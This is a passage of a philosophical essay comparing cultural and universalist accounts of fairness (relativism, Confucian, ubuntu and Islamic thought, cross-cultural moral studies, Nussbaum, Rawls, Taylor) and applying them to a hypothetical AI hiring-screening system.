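Herskovits had colonial rule in mind. Europeans had taken control of other peoples' affairs on the grounds that those peoples were backward, and slave owners had helped to write the American Declaration of Independence. This history is a good reason to be suspicious when powerful countries announce universal principles, but it does not establish his conclusion. A person who cannot rank whole cultures can still have good grounds for condemning a particular practice. The demand that everyone respect other cultures is itself a universal standard.

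The anthropologist Julian Steward raised this difficulty with the American Anthropological Association at the time. He doubted that his colleagues meant to approve of caste in India or of "the racial caste system of the United States", and he pointed out that young Germans had realised their personalities through the Nazi youth movement. Herskovits had allowed people to appeal to a country's "underlying cultural values" against a government that oppressed its citizens or attacked its neighbours. Steward thought this exception undermined the whole argument, because someone has to decide which values are underlying.

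The American Anthropological Association later changed its position, and in 1999 its members voted for a declaration in defence of human rights. Its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) points out that Herskovits wrote in a personal capacity, but still describes earlier attempts to define human rights as "culture-bound".

Nguyen and Nguyen extend the same suspicion to AI in *Incorporating Cultural Values Into Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Principles*, where they deny that there is a universal code of AI ethics. They cite, among other evidence, a review of published guidelines that found none produced independently in Africa or South America. That is a serious complaint about who took part, but including African and South American authors would not require anyone to accept that fairness is relative.

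### Confucian thought: roles and just hierarchy

The classical Confucian philosopher Xunzi, who wrote in the third century BCE, defended rank. He reasoned that if everyone had the same position and the same desires, there would not be enough to go round and people would fight, so the ancient kings established ranks. But Confucius told rulers to worry less about scarcity than about uneven distribution. Tan (2016), in *Why Equality and Which Inequalities?*, concludes that the early Confucians valued neither equality nor inequality for its own sake. They accepted inequalities based on virtue, objected to large social and economic ones, and judged both by their effect on good government.

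In Confucian ethics, what one person owes another depends on their relationship. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, describes Confucian fairness as harmony among people who fulfil their roles as child, parent or doctor, and contrasts this with impartial equality. Ahmad discusses software that would predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and suggests that in a Confucian setting it should help the family deliberate.

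The political theorists Bell and Wang, in *Just Hierarchy*, use Chinese thought to argue that some hierarchies are good, though they reject those of race, sex and caste. *The Case for Hierarchy*, their 2020 essay in Palladium, argues that a hierarchy is bad when it becomes fixed and serves only the people at the top while harming those at the bottom. Authority of the old over the young can pass this test, because people tend to understand others better as they age and because the young will one day be old. The authority of rulers has to benefit the ruled. Bell and Wang support the claim about age with psychological research, but that research concerns averages and is weak evidence about any particular senior colleague.

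The economist Yao Yang and the political theorist Qin Zizhong set out a more egalitarian Confucianism in *Who Will Finally Be Able to Resolve the "Inequality" Problem?* (2021). They follow the historian Xu Fuguan, who credited Confucius with changing the basis of the distinction between superior and inferior people from class to moral effort. Mencius later taught that anyone could become a sage. Yao and Qin conclude that schools, businesses and ordinary freedoms should be open to all, but political participation and public office only to people with the right abilities and character. They would also compensate people whose circumstances severely hold them back, such as people with disabilities and children from poor families, but not people of average endowment who only have to work harder.

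None of these writers discusses the hiring system, so any Confucian verdict on it is an inference. The clearest is that a system that lowers the applicant's score because she looked after her parent penalises her for a virtue, since such care is a child's duty. Bell and Wang's argument about age would give the branch manager some support for weighing a long-serving employee's recommendation, provided that the employee meant to help the company and not to do a friend a favour. Yao and Qin's principles would rule out excluding women and favour extra help for applicants from very poor families.

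Confucians could still disagree about the applicant with the gap. *Confucian propriety without inequality* draws on Daoist and feminist ideas to argue that harmony does not need hierarchy, and that Confucian values have often served to oppress women. A reader persuaded by this might agree that the low score is unfair but also ask why the daughter rather than a son spent three years at home.

### Ubuntu: a person through other persons

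Ubuntu is a southern African word for humanity or humaneness, and people often explain it with the saying "a person is a person through other persons". In *African Moral Theory and Public Governance*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz turns the idea into the principle that an act is right insofar as it prizes harmony with others. Harmony has two parts. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as "we" and work on common projects. They show solidarity when they help each other for the other's sake. Workers and managers often identify with each other without showing solidarity, while an anonymous donor to charity helps people without identifying with them.

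Metz argues that an ethic of close relationships does not justify favouring the nephew, though some African officials defend favouritism by saying that charity begins at home. A man may rescue his own child before a stranger, but he may not kill a stranger to obtain a liver for his child. In Metz's view, people must not promote friendly relationships by unfriendly means, as an official does by giving jobs to relatives at the public's expense. He rejects nepotism even when two candidates are equally qualified, because officials would start to see their friends as better qualified than they were, and the public would suspect them of bias anyway. He recommends choosing between such candidates at random.

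Metz does allow a state to give some hiring preference to veterans and to members of groups it has seriously wronged, even if they are slightly less qualified. He argues that someone who has wronged a friend should repair that friendship before making new ones. He therefore sees preferential hiring as a form of apology, which, unlike compensation, need not match each person's exact losses. He accepts that a state should hold back if the policy would badly damage public services or turn large parts of the public against each other.

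Metz is writing about government jobs, but he thinks the theory can also be used to judge companies. By extension, a company that had refused to hire women engineers for decades would owe women some preference now, while a new company with no such history would not have the same reason to prefer them. The union representative would therefore need to know the company's past as well as the number of women on the list. Metz also holds that people cannot share a life if the terms on which they deal with each other are unclear, which suggests that a secret scoring system would be unfair even if it were accurate. The three years of care look like a clear example of solidarity.

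It is debatable how far these judgements are African. Metz calls his theory a philosophical construction from beliefs common in sub-Saharan Africa and does not claim that most people there hold it. Metz (2011), in *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, answers critics who find ubuntu too vague, too dismissive of individual freedom and too closely tied to small traditional communities. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that Metz rejects metaphysical foundations for morality while relying on some of his own.

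Sabelo Mhlambi has applied ubuntu directly to AI. As McKenna and Tshuma (2026) summarise his work in *Insidious by Design*, automated decisions can violate the relationships that make someone a person, as well as individual rights, because the designers of these systems assume that people are separate individuals. On this account, scoring a job applicant from a file, without anyone dealing with her as a member of a community, could be a wrong in itself, though this application to hiring is again an inference.

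McKenna and Tshuma looked for such assumptions in four AI chatbots. They submitted 112 prompts, most of which asked the chatbot to continue a story about a character with one of twelve names. A character called Nompilo Tshuma woke up in a poor area, sustained by her family's sacrifices, while one called Schalk had a bursary and an engineering society to join. McKenna and Tshuma interpret the stories as reflecting a Western, individualist picture of the person. But the study was small and exploratory, and the stories could simply reflect racial stereotyping, which an individualist would also object to.

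### Justice and equality in Islamic thought

Arabic has separate words for justice, *adl*, and equality, *musawah*. *Adl* is the broader moral demand to give people what they are due, which does not always mean giving them the same. The Quran commands believers to judge with *adl* and to give what they hold in trust to those entitled to it. Ahmad connects *adl* with mercy, *shura* (consultation), and the idea that life is a trust from God.

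Inheritance shows how equality and fairness can differ. The Quran gives a son twice a daughter's share, and traditional jurists defend the rule as just because a man must support his family from his wealth and a woman need not. Reformers reply that many women now support families as well. Musawah, a movement founded in Malaysia in 2009, argues that there can be no justice in the family without equality. Both sides appeal to *adl* (justice), and they disagree partly about whether the facts that once justified unequal shares still hold.

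The texts are unusually direct about hiring. In the Quran, a woman advises her father to employ Moses because the best man to hire is strong and trustworthy. The medieval jurist Ibn Taymiyya treated public office as a trust, and held that an official who passed over the most suitable candidate for a relative or friend betrayed it. If the same standards apply to the company, appointing the nephew would be unjust, and so would using a score that measured ability and ignored honesty. The duty to consult would support letting the applicant explain her gap, which resulted from fulfilling another duty, to her parent. Muslims would be less likely to agree with each other about the small number of women on the list. Someone who thinks *adl* allows the sexes different roles may not object to it, while a supporter of Musawah probably would.

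A Confucian, a follower of Metz and a Muslim jurist could all reject the unqualified nephew for different reasons, the kind of agreement Rawls called an overlapping consensus. This counts against the idea that people from separate traditions must reach different verdicts. But it is weak evidence, since Metz, Yao and Qin all write in conversation with Western philosophy, and the nephew is an easy case.

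### Who speaks for a tradition

People within a moral tradition can disagree about fairness as deeply as people from different traditions. B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable and later led the drafting of India's constitution, attacked caste in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936). In response to defenders who called caste a division of labour, he argued that it divided and ranked the labourers, and gave them work according to their parents' status instead of their trained abilities. He urged Hindus to reject the authority of the scriptures that supported it. Caste remains important for AI, and one criticism of standard fairness measures in India is that they overlook it.

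Anyone asking what "the Indian tradition" requires of a shortlist would have to choose between Ambedkar and his opponents. Hominh also uses Ambedkar's arguments to criticise the philosopher Bai Tongdong, who defends Confucian meritocracy on the grounds that people have equal moral potential but do not develop it equally.

Governments have their own reasons for presenting a tradition as united. In the 1993 Bangkok Declaration, Asian governments accepted that human rights "are universal in nature" but asked others to bear in mind "national and regional particularities". Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, defended "Asian values", which Nguyen and Nguyen list as social harmony, collective prosperity, respect for authority and a preference for the community over the individual. Lee believed these values encouraged economic growth and prevented social problems.

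The governments accepted the principle of universal rights, so the declaration is not a relativist text. They disagreed with their critics about who should interpret those rights in a particular country. In 2012 the member states of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, adopted a similar formula.

The economist Amartya Sen replied that Asia, with more than half of the world's people, has no single set of values. Its history includes rulers such as Ashoka and Akbar, who promoted tolerance, and Confucius himself advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offended him. Sen also denied that officials have special authority to say what their culture values, since dissidents belong to the same culture. More than a hundred non-governmental organisations from the region met in Bangkok in 1993 and issued their own declaration, which supports his argument by defending universal human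 rights as rooted in many cultures.

Sen's reply refutes the claim that a government can settle what its people find fair by announcing it. It is a weaker objection to Walzer, who expects people to argue about their traditions. It also does not rule out regional differences. Nguyen and Nguyen quote the political scientist Donald Emmerson, who rejected as untenable the idea that some values exist only in Asia but suggested finding out which values Asians hold.

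### What dissenters can appeal to

Suppose that everyone in one branch except the applicant thinks that three years at home should keep her off the shortlist. If a fair shortlist is one that fits the branch's shared understanding, then she is mistaken to call it unfair, as a visitor might be mistaken about which side of the road to drive on. But she already knows what her colleagues think, and her claim is that they are wrong. *Society against societies* explains that, on Walzer's view, a critic may show that a society fails by its own standards but cannot condemn a caste society for failing by anyone else's. Dworkin thought this missed the point of justice, which is "our critic not our mirror".

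Walzer answers that critics seldom need an outside standard. When they complain that the rich are buying offices, or that the poor are punished instead of the guilty, they appeal to principles their neighbours already claim to accept. In *Spheres of Justice* he writes that if villagers at the bottom of a caste system are secretly angry about it, the principles behind their anger must also have a part in the village's justice. The shared understanding then includes the dissenters' view, and the people at the top cannot define it alone.

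Dworkin pressed him on how to choose between rival interpretations of a tradition. If the best interpretation is the one closest to what justice really requires, then justice does not depend on the tradition. If it is the one that fits most of what people do, the reformer's interpretation will usually lose. Dworkin also observed that people who share a tradition's abstract principles often disagree about what they require in practice. Everyone in the branch may agree that hiring should reward merit, but their tradition may not settle whether the gap matters.

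The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) contains what is probably the best reply. He argued that a tradition is an argument that continues over generations, and that it can fail by its own standards. Its members may find that they cannot solve problems they consider serious, and that a rival tradition offers both a solution and an explanation of why their own could not provide one. They can then have good reasons to change their minds without first finding a standard that belongs to no tradition. Ambedkar's life fits this fairly well. He told Hindus that they might find support for liberty and equality in their own Upanishads, but he eventually gave up on reform, and in 1956 he became a Buddhist along with several hundred thousand followers.

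The reply works for the applicant if her colleagues praise people who look after their parents, because they will struggle to defend a score that penalizes her for doing it. If they see no value in such care and know of no problem their attitude causes, she can still say they are wrong, but MacIntyre's account gives them no reason to listen.

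## The view that all cultures share a core of fairness

The second of the four views holds that all cultures share a core of fairness, much as they seem to share approval of helping relatives. Most colleagues would see some value in looking after a parent. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral rules and found approval of helping relatives in 47 and disapproval in none. Caring for a frail relative was one of their standard examples.

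There are two arguments for this view. The empirical argument is that fairness norms solve problems of cooperation that every society has, so we should find them everywhere. The moral argument is that all people have equal standing, whether or not their culture accepts it. Evidence about what people believe could refute the empirical argument but not the moral one.

### Fair division in 60 societies

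Curry and colleagues see morality as a collection of solutions to problems that arise when people could all gain by cooperating. They define fairness as the solution to a dispute over something divisible. Two hunters who both claim a carcass could fight over it, but both will probably do better if they split it. One solution in game theory is to divide it according to bargaining power, which gives equal shares only if the hunters are equally powerful.

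The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good. To test this, Curry and colleagues used archived ethnographies of a sample of 60 societies from six regions, each with at least 1,200 pages of description. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 works, the oldest published in 1704. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved their disagreements through discussion.

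Of the 962 moral judgements collected, 961 were approving. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a sign of dominance.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval (of 60) | Approving paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 |
| Helping relatives | 47 | 214 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 |
| Reciprocity (returning favours and injuries) | 43 | 151 |
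| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 |
| Bravery | 32 | 101 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 | 17 |

Fair division is by far the rarest of the seven behaviours, but Curry and colleagues give good reasons not to conclude that the other 51 societies lacked it. They counted a division only if it settled or prevented a dispute, so they left out a lot of general praise for sharing. The ethnographers were also not looking for these rules, and the more paragraphs the archive had about a society, the more of the behaviours appeared.

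But this also means the case for fairness as a universal norm rests on 17 paragraphs. The coders also found fairness hard to recognise. Before they discussed their results, both sides saw it in 22 paragraphs, and only one side saw it in another 185. The study is decent evidence that societies rarely condemn fair division, which is weaker than evidence that they all value it.

Another explanation they suggest, which matters more for hiring, is that people in these societies dealt mostly with relatives, neighbours and superiors, and seldom with mobile strangers of equal status. Applicants to an international company are mostly strangers to it and to each other. If this explanation is correct, many societies had little occasion to develop the norm that such a company most needs.

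Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each of the seven behaviours. They again found most of the seven in most societies, in every region. Word counts allow a much larger survey, but they provide less information about what the people described considered a fair share.

### Equal shares or reward by merit

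Even if every society approves of fair division, that approval may be too general to settle how anyone should divide anything. Curry and colleagues' coding instructions count a division as fair if people share the proceeds of joint work equally, impartially or according to effort. A society that always gave equal shares and one that always paid by results would both have counted as evidence for the same universal norm.

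Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban raised this problem in a comment published with the study. They described an experiment in which two people earned a sum of money and one did three times as much work as the other. The harder worker thought a three-to-one split was fairer, while the other thought an equal split was. Curry and colleagues replied that their theory predicts this, because people who can choose between several ways of cooperating will prefer the one that benefits them most. In defending the theory this way, they also conceded that both splits are solutions and that the theory does not determine which is fairer.

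Reciprocity is no more specific. An employer who agrees to repay workers for what they contribute still has to decide whether to measure that by hours, results or years of service.

The seven rules can also conflict. The coding instructions list preferential treatment for one's family as an example of helping relatives, and division without favouritism as an example of fairness. An engineer who gets his nephew onto the shortlist follows one apparently universal rule and breaks another. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies resolve such conflicts, but they had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others.

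The philosopher David Wong, who also commented on the study, doubted that every serious conflict of this kind has a single correct resolution. He pointed out that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi said a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Both thinkers belonged to the same tradition and held the two values in conflict.

Societies may also disagree about whom the rules protect. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2022), in *Moral Universalism*, surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries about how people should treat those close to them compared with strangers. They found large differences within and between countries. So two societies could agree that favouritism is wrong and still disagree about whether helping a nephew is favouritism.

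Defenders of a shared core can answer that even a general norm rules out some conduct. A recruiter who sells places on the shortlist, or who takes all the credit for joint work, breaks any version of it. Curry and colleagues also expect societies to rank the seven values according to the problems of cooperation they face, so some moral differences could come from differences in circumstances. That could reasonably explain why one branch prefers loyalty and another prefers test scores, but it would not settle how head office should treat an applicant who has one and lacks the other.

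### Is fairness one concern or two?

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, used to treat fairness as a single concern, alongside care, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) split it into equality, meaning equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, meaning reward according to merit or contribution. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the populations that psychologists have mostly studied.

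Researchers developed a new questionnaire with people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, then gave it to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each. Five of these countries were in Latin America (Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru), five in Europe (Belgium, France, Ireland, Russia and Switzerland) and five in Africa (Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa). The other four were Japan, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. People rated how well each statement described them, from 1 to 5. One statement about equality was that the world would be better if everyone earned the same. One about proportionality was that harder workers should end up with more money.

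Atari and colleagues found that, in most countries, how much people care about equality is only weakly related to how much they care about proportionality, or reward according to merit. The average correlation within countries was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. People who scored high on one value did not consistently score high or low on the other, so the two are neither the same thing nor opposite ends of one scale.

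This result gives some support to the idea of a shared core. The questionnaire separated the two concerns in all 19 countries, and the average score was higher for proportionality than for equality in each. The gap was smallest in Switzerland (3.84 against 3.27) and largest in Nigeria (4.14 against 2.90). The wording of the statements may explain part of this pattern. Most of the equality statements call for equal incomes or resources, which is a radical demand, whereas it is easy to agree that effort deserves a reward. None of the equality statements is about whether employers should treat applicants alike.

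But the split counts against the core being a single standard. People everywhere may recognise both concerns, yet the two lead to different answers whenever contributions differ, and the results don't show how to combine them. Mohammad Atari drew a similar conclusion in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, saying the work suggests "a lot of diversity in moral judgments around the globe". Curry and colleagues emphasise what societies have in common, though their evidence is compatible with his.

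People within the same country also disagree about fairness. Atari and colleagues found that people on the left cared more about equality and people on the right more about proportionality. According to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, proportionality can "bridge" the two sides, because both value it. Atari and colleagues also report that equality was slightly more central to people's moral thinking in WEIRD countries and proportionality slightly more central elsewhere, but that comparison covered only 14 countries and both results could easily be chance. Everyone in the sample had enough education to complete an online survey, and the sample did not include the small-scale societies that provide much of the evidence in Curry's study.

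Even if people worldwide preferred proportionality, a company would still have to choose a mathematical measure of fairness, because someone who believes in rewarding merit could defend either equal opportunity or predictive parity.

### From what people accept to what is right

A norm can be found in every culture and still be wrong. The seven behaviours in Curry's study include deferring to superiors, and its examples of reciprocity include revenge. Respect for property was the most widespread, but Curry and colleagues note that societies varied in what people could own, which in some cases included other people. If wide acceptance made a norm right, slavery would have been right wherever the accepted rules of property allowed it.

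If societies with little contact arrive at the same rule, their agreement may still be evidence that the rule is just, much as independent witnesses who tell the same story are probably reporting a real event. But according to the theory of morality as cooperation, societies share the rule because groups that follow it get along better, which would happen whether or not the rule was just.

Curry and colleagues would not accept the contrast. They hold that calling something morally good means that it solves a problem of cooperation, and that whether it does so doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The company could therefore test favouritism by checking whether it makes engineers less willing to work together, as it might well do. But people can also cooperate on terrible terms. A caste system may keep the peace for centuries, and a person at the bottom of it can admit this and still ask why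 she should have the worst place. Her objection needs a further principle, that she counts as much as anyone else.

### Nussbaum's capabilities

The second argument starts from that principle. The best-known recent version comes from the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wanted a standard for judging how societies treat women. Her paper *In Defense of Universal Values* argues that an international feminism must make recommendations across boundaries of culture, religion and class. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* presents her theory as an attempt to end the stalemate between people who think moral norms hold only within a community and people who defend universal norms. Critics find universal norms either too thin to be useful or full of hidden local assumptions.

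Nussbaum asks what each person is actually able to do and be. These capabilities include being able to live in good health, to form attachments to other people and to seek work on an equal basis with others. Amartya Sen had developed the idea in economics without setting a minimum level or drawing up a fixed list. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, adds both. She argues from human dignity that every society owes each of its members at least a threshold level of ten central capabilities.

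By this standard, a branch that refused to hire women would wrong them even if everyone in the country approved, including the women. Nussbaum argues that people who have never had an opportunity often stop wanting it, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they are being treated fairly. Her view gives a dissenter a stronger position than Walzer's or MacIntyre's does, because the dissenter does not have to find support for her complaint in her neighbours' beliefs.

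Nussbaum has two replies to the charge that she is imposing Western values. Her list of capabilities is deliberately general, so that each society can work out the details. It also requires societies to give people opportunities, not to make people use them. A person who fasts for religious reasons has the capability to be well nourished, while a starving person does not. Similarly, a woman who prefers to stay at home loses nothing if employers must consider the women who apply.

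It is harder to say why anyone who rejects the list should accept it. In a 2012 lecture, also called *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum said that people all over the world are struggling for lives worthy of human dignity. That is plausible, but people can share the concept of dignity and hold rival conceptions of it, as they can with fairness. A traditionalist may sincerely believe that women have dignity and that a separate role in the family honours it. Kao, in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, describes Nussbaum's idea of dignity as only "purportedly" intuitive. Kao also identifies a second part of Nussbaum's justification, reflective equilibrium, which is Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. This method can expose inconsistencies, such as praising daughters for their care and penalising them for it, but people who begin with different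 judgements may still end with different principles.

I think the position's strength, and also its weakness, is that a defender can say that disagreement does not rule out a right answer, and that people who deny others equal standing often benefit from doing so.

The claim does not depend on anyone's consent, so critics can use it to condemn a society whose members all accept its practices, but for the same reason it may not persuade those members.

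The list also leaves most hiring decisions open. It requires that the applicant with the three-year gap and her rival both be able to seek work on equal terms. But if the company has one post and both applicants are already well above the threshold, the theory does not determine who should get it.

### Human rights as a basis for AI

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, propose human rights as the shared standard for AI. They worry that researchers, mostly in Western institutions, build local values into systems used everywhere. Human rights belong to everyone by birth, and a committee with members from several continents drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

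The proposal would widen the kinds of discrimination that fairness researchers look for. Much of the early work dealt with American policing, lending and housing, so researchers concentrated on race and gender. The declaration also forbids distinctions based on language, religion, social origin, property and birth. A company that followed it would check whether its system gives lower scores to applicants who write in a regional dialect or come from a poor district, even where national law does not protect them. Prabhakaran and colleagues reviewed 138 papers and abstracts from a leading fairness conference in 2019 and 2020 and found only one research paper and two tutorials that engaged with human rights scholarship.

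A rights approach also assigns responsibility. Under United Nations principles from 2011, businesses should identify and prevent the harm they might do to people's rights, so a company could not excuse itself by saying that it meant well or that another firm supplied its software.

Prabhakaran and colleagues agree with critics who say that rights leave out collective goods and the distribution of wealth, but reply that respecting rights is still necessary for ethical AI, though not sufficient. They answer relativists with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's concept of "relative universality", the idea that human rights are a minimal response to threats that modern institutions pose to people in every culture. Other critics see human rights as a form of imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that Western states have used rights selectively, but point out that anti-colonial movements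 used them too, and that people from the Global South helped build the institutions that protect them.

AI developers and governments have since used human rights in similar ways, though not necessarily because of this proposal. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic published principles for training its Claude models, including some based on the Universal Declaration. Under one principle, the model was to prefer the answer that discriminated least by language, religion, birth and other characteristics the declaration lists. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature. Ahn proposes checking minimum rights before anything else, which gives them much the same role as Prabhakaran and colleagues do.

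The right to non-discrimination is still too general to settle the dispute over the shortlist. Prabhakaran and colleagues say that a system violates this right when it treats people worse, "without due cause", because of an attribute such as race or gender. The recruiter and the union representative could both accept this and disagree about what counts as due cause. The applicant with the gap would first have to show that penalizing time spent on care amounts to penalizing her for being a woman. Prabhakaran and colleagues can fairly reply that they offer a baseline to build on in each context, and that a baseline which protects a religious minority from exclusion is worth having even if it doesn't settle which of two engineers should rank higher.

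It is less clear what makes the baseline binding. Prabhakaran and colleagues appeal to the value of every human life, but when they argue that human rights suit a world of many cultures, they rely mainly on the support for these rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. If the rights are binding because of that support, a culture can escape them by withholding it. If they are binding regardless, the support cannot be what justifies them, and Prabhakaran and colleagues need something like Nussbaum's account of dignity, which is itself disputed.

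## The view that cultures can agree on principles without agreeing on reasons

The third of the four views is that people can agree on a principle without sharing an account of human dignity. Each can support it for their own reasons.

### Maritain and the UNESCO survey

The best-known statement of this idea comes from the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, in his 1949 introduction to a UNESCO collection of essays on human rights. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, quotes a passage in which Maritain says he is certain that his own justification of human rights is the only sound one. But Maritain still agreed about the rights with people who were just as certain of a different or even opposite justification. He also recalled a meeting where someone was surprised that bitter ideological opponents had agreed on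 a list of rights, and the opponents replied that they agreed as long as nobody asked them why.

The collection grew out of a survey that the anthropologist Mark Goodale describes in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In March and April 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires on the philosophical foundations of human rights to thinkers, politicians, religious figures and institutions. About 60 replied, and their reasons differed widely. Gandhi thought that people earned rights by doing their duty. The Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu wrote that Chinese ethics had taught people to fulfil duties to their neighbours more than to claim rights. A committee that included Lo reviewed the replies in Paris that summer and reported on the principles it thought the replies shared.

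Some writers later treated the survey as proof that every culture already accepted human rights. Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, calls that conclusion implausible, and the details of the survey support him. UNESCO enclosed a list of rights with the questionnaire, so respondents did not arrive at the same list independently. The 1949 collection contained 30 replies. Goodale found 22 more in the archives, along with refusals from people who rejected the project. One came from Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought the time for general resolutions about liberty had passed. Herskovits had sent the UNESCO committee a draft of his warning about Western values, but the collection did not mention it.

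The survey did not shape the Declaration either. Most members of the drafting commission had apparently never heard of the survey, and in December 1947 the commission voted 8 to 4 against circulating UNESCO's report or using it in its work. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, describes Maritain's formal part in the drafting as brief.

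The United Nations General Assembly's vote on the Declaration a year later is better evidence for Maritain's idea. Forty-eight countries voted in favour, including Egypt, India, China, Thailand and the United States, and none voted against. But Saudi Arabia, South Africa and six communist states abstained, and much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote.

### What the parties agree on and what they leave out

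Suppose the company's branches consider a rule that the screening system must not lower anyone's score for time spent looking after a parent. A Confucian manager supports it because such care is a child's duty. The union representative supports it because women do more of this work, so a penalty for it would fall mainly on women. The accountant supports it because such a gap in employment doesn't predict engineering ability. They write down the rule without the reasons, and they still disagree about other matters.

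The reasons still matter after the parties agree, because they cover different cases. If the next applicant spent three years at home with small children, the union representative will want to extend the rule to her, but the manager's reason is about duties to parents and may not cover her. If another spent three years travelling, only the accountant has any reason to protect him. An agreement without shared reasons holds for the cases the parties had in mind, but may fail in the first case where their reasons lead to different answers.

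### Rawls's overlapping consensus

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, developed the idea for a single democratic society. He thought free citizens would always disagree about religion and the purpose of life, and only an oppressive state could make them share one doctrine. He therefore looked for a conception of justice that covered only the main political, social and economic institutions, and that people with different doctrines could each support for their own reasons. He compared its principles to theorems that people reach from different premises. In his example, a believer supports the basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, and a follower of Kant or Mill supports them because of the value of autonomy or individuality. A third person supports them without relying on a wider doctrine, because he thinks the political values they express normally outweigh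 whatever conflicts with them.

Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps only while it serves that side's interests, like a treaty between rival states. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because neither side could win, and either would have stopped if it had become dominant. In an overlapping consensus, people keep supporting the principle even if their side becomes strong enough to ignore it.

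This idea is difficult to extend to a company with branches in five countries. Rawls assumed that citizens had in common a stock of political ideas from about three centuries of democratic thought and practice, which people in different countries may not share. He also held that agreement on a conception of justice is "worthless" unless people agree on how to assess evidence and decide whether an institution satisfies it. Two branches might both accept that an applicant's sex must not count against her, while one checks the system for equalised odds and the other for predictive parity. The same shortlist can pass one check and fail the other, so by Rawls's standard the branches do not yet have an effective agreement.

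### A narrower agreement between societies

Rawls (1993), in *The Law of Peoples*, asked what liberal democracies could agree on with non-liberal societies. His main example is a peaceful, hierarchical society, perhaps with a state religion. It does not treat its members as free and equal citizens, but its law takes everyone's basic interests into account, and its officials must listen to dissent and give a conscientious reply. Rawls argued that such a society would accept the same principles for relations between peoples as a democracy would, including respect for treaties, no right to wage war except in self-defence, and a short list of human rights.

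Rawls's list covers rights to subsistence and security, personal property, and freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupations. It also includes some liberty of conscience, the right to emigrate, and formal equality, such as treating similar cases alike. Rawls left out several stronger egalitarian principles that are part of his own theory, including fair equality of opportunity, the principle that people with the same talent and motivation should have the same prospects whatever class they were born into.

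This omission matters a great deal for hiring. If Rawls was right about what such societies could accept, they would agree that like cases should be treated alike, a maxim that supports rival fairness measures, but not on the principle that would help an applicant from a bad school. His requirement that officials answer dissent is more useful to her because it would at least support a right to an explanation, though he was writing about governments, not companies.

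Audard objects that Rawls's theory tolerates too many limits on human rights, and reports that cultural relativists such as John Gray still find it too liberal for non-Western cultures. Rawls's argument gives the relativists some support, because liberal societies work out the principles first and the others then accept them. Macedo, in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, quotes Rawls's claim that a people can reasonably ask other societies to treat it as an equal even if its own members are not fully equal. By analogy, a branch could insist that head office respect its hiring standards even if those standards kept women off its shortlists.

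### Taylor's unforced consensus

Taylor adopted Rawls's term but applied it to civilisations that share no political culture. He also separated three things that people often accept or reject together. The first is norms of conduct, such as not killing. The second is the Western legal form, in which a norm becomes a right that a person holds, can waive and can help to enforce. The third is a philosophy that gives great importance to the individual and to consent. Taylor thought a society might adopt either the legal form or the philosophy without the other, although he suspected that both would need changes. Two countries could therefore agree that employers must not reject women for being women, even if one enforces the rule by letting applicants sue and the other by sending inspectors.

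Taylor's main example is Thailand, where social reformers have tried to base human rights on Buddhism. According to the philosopher Tim Connolly's summary, Taylor found two promising starting points: the Buddhist belief that people must take responsibility for their own enlightenment, and the doctrine of non-violence, which forbids coercing others. A Thai reformer and a Western liberal could both conclude that the state should leave people's consciences alone, though only the liberal starts from the importance of individual freedom.

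The example shows that reformers could find such reasons in their tradition, but not that most Thai Buddhists accept them. Buddhists have also criticised human rights. Fleming considers their criticisms in *The Purification of the Mind and the Encounter with Those who Suffer*, with particular attention to the Thai monk Prayudh Payutto.

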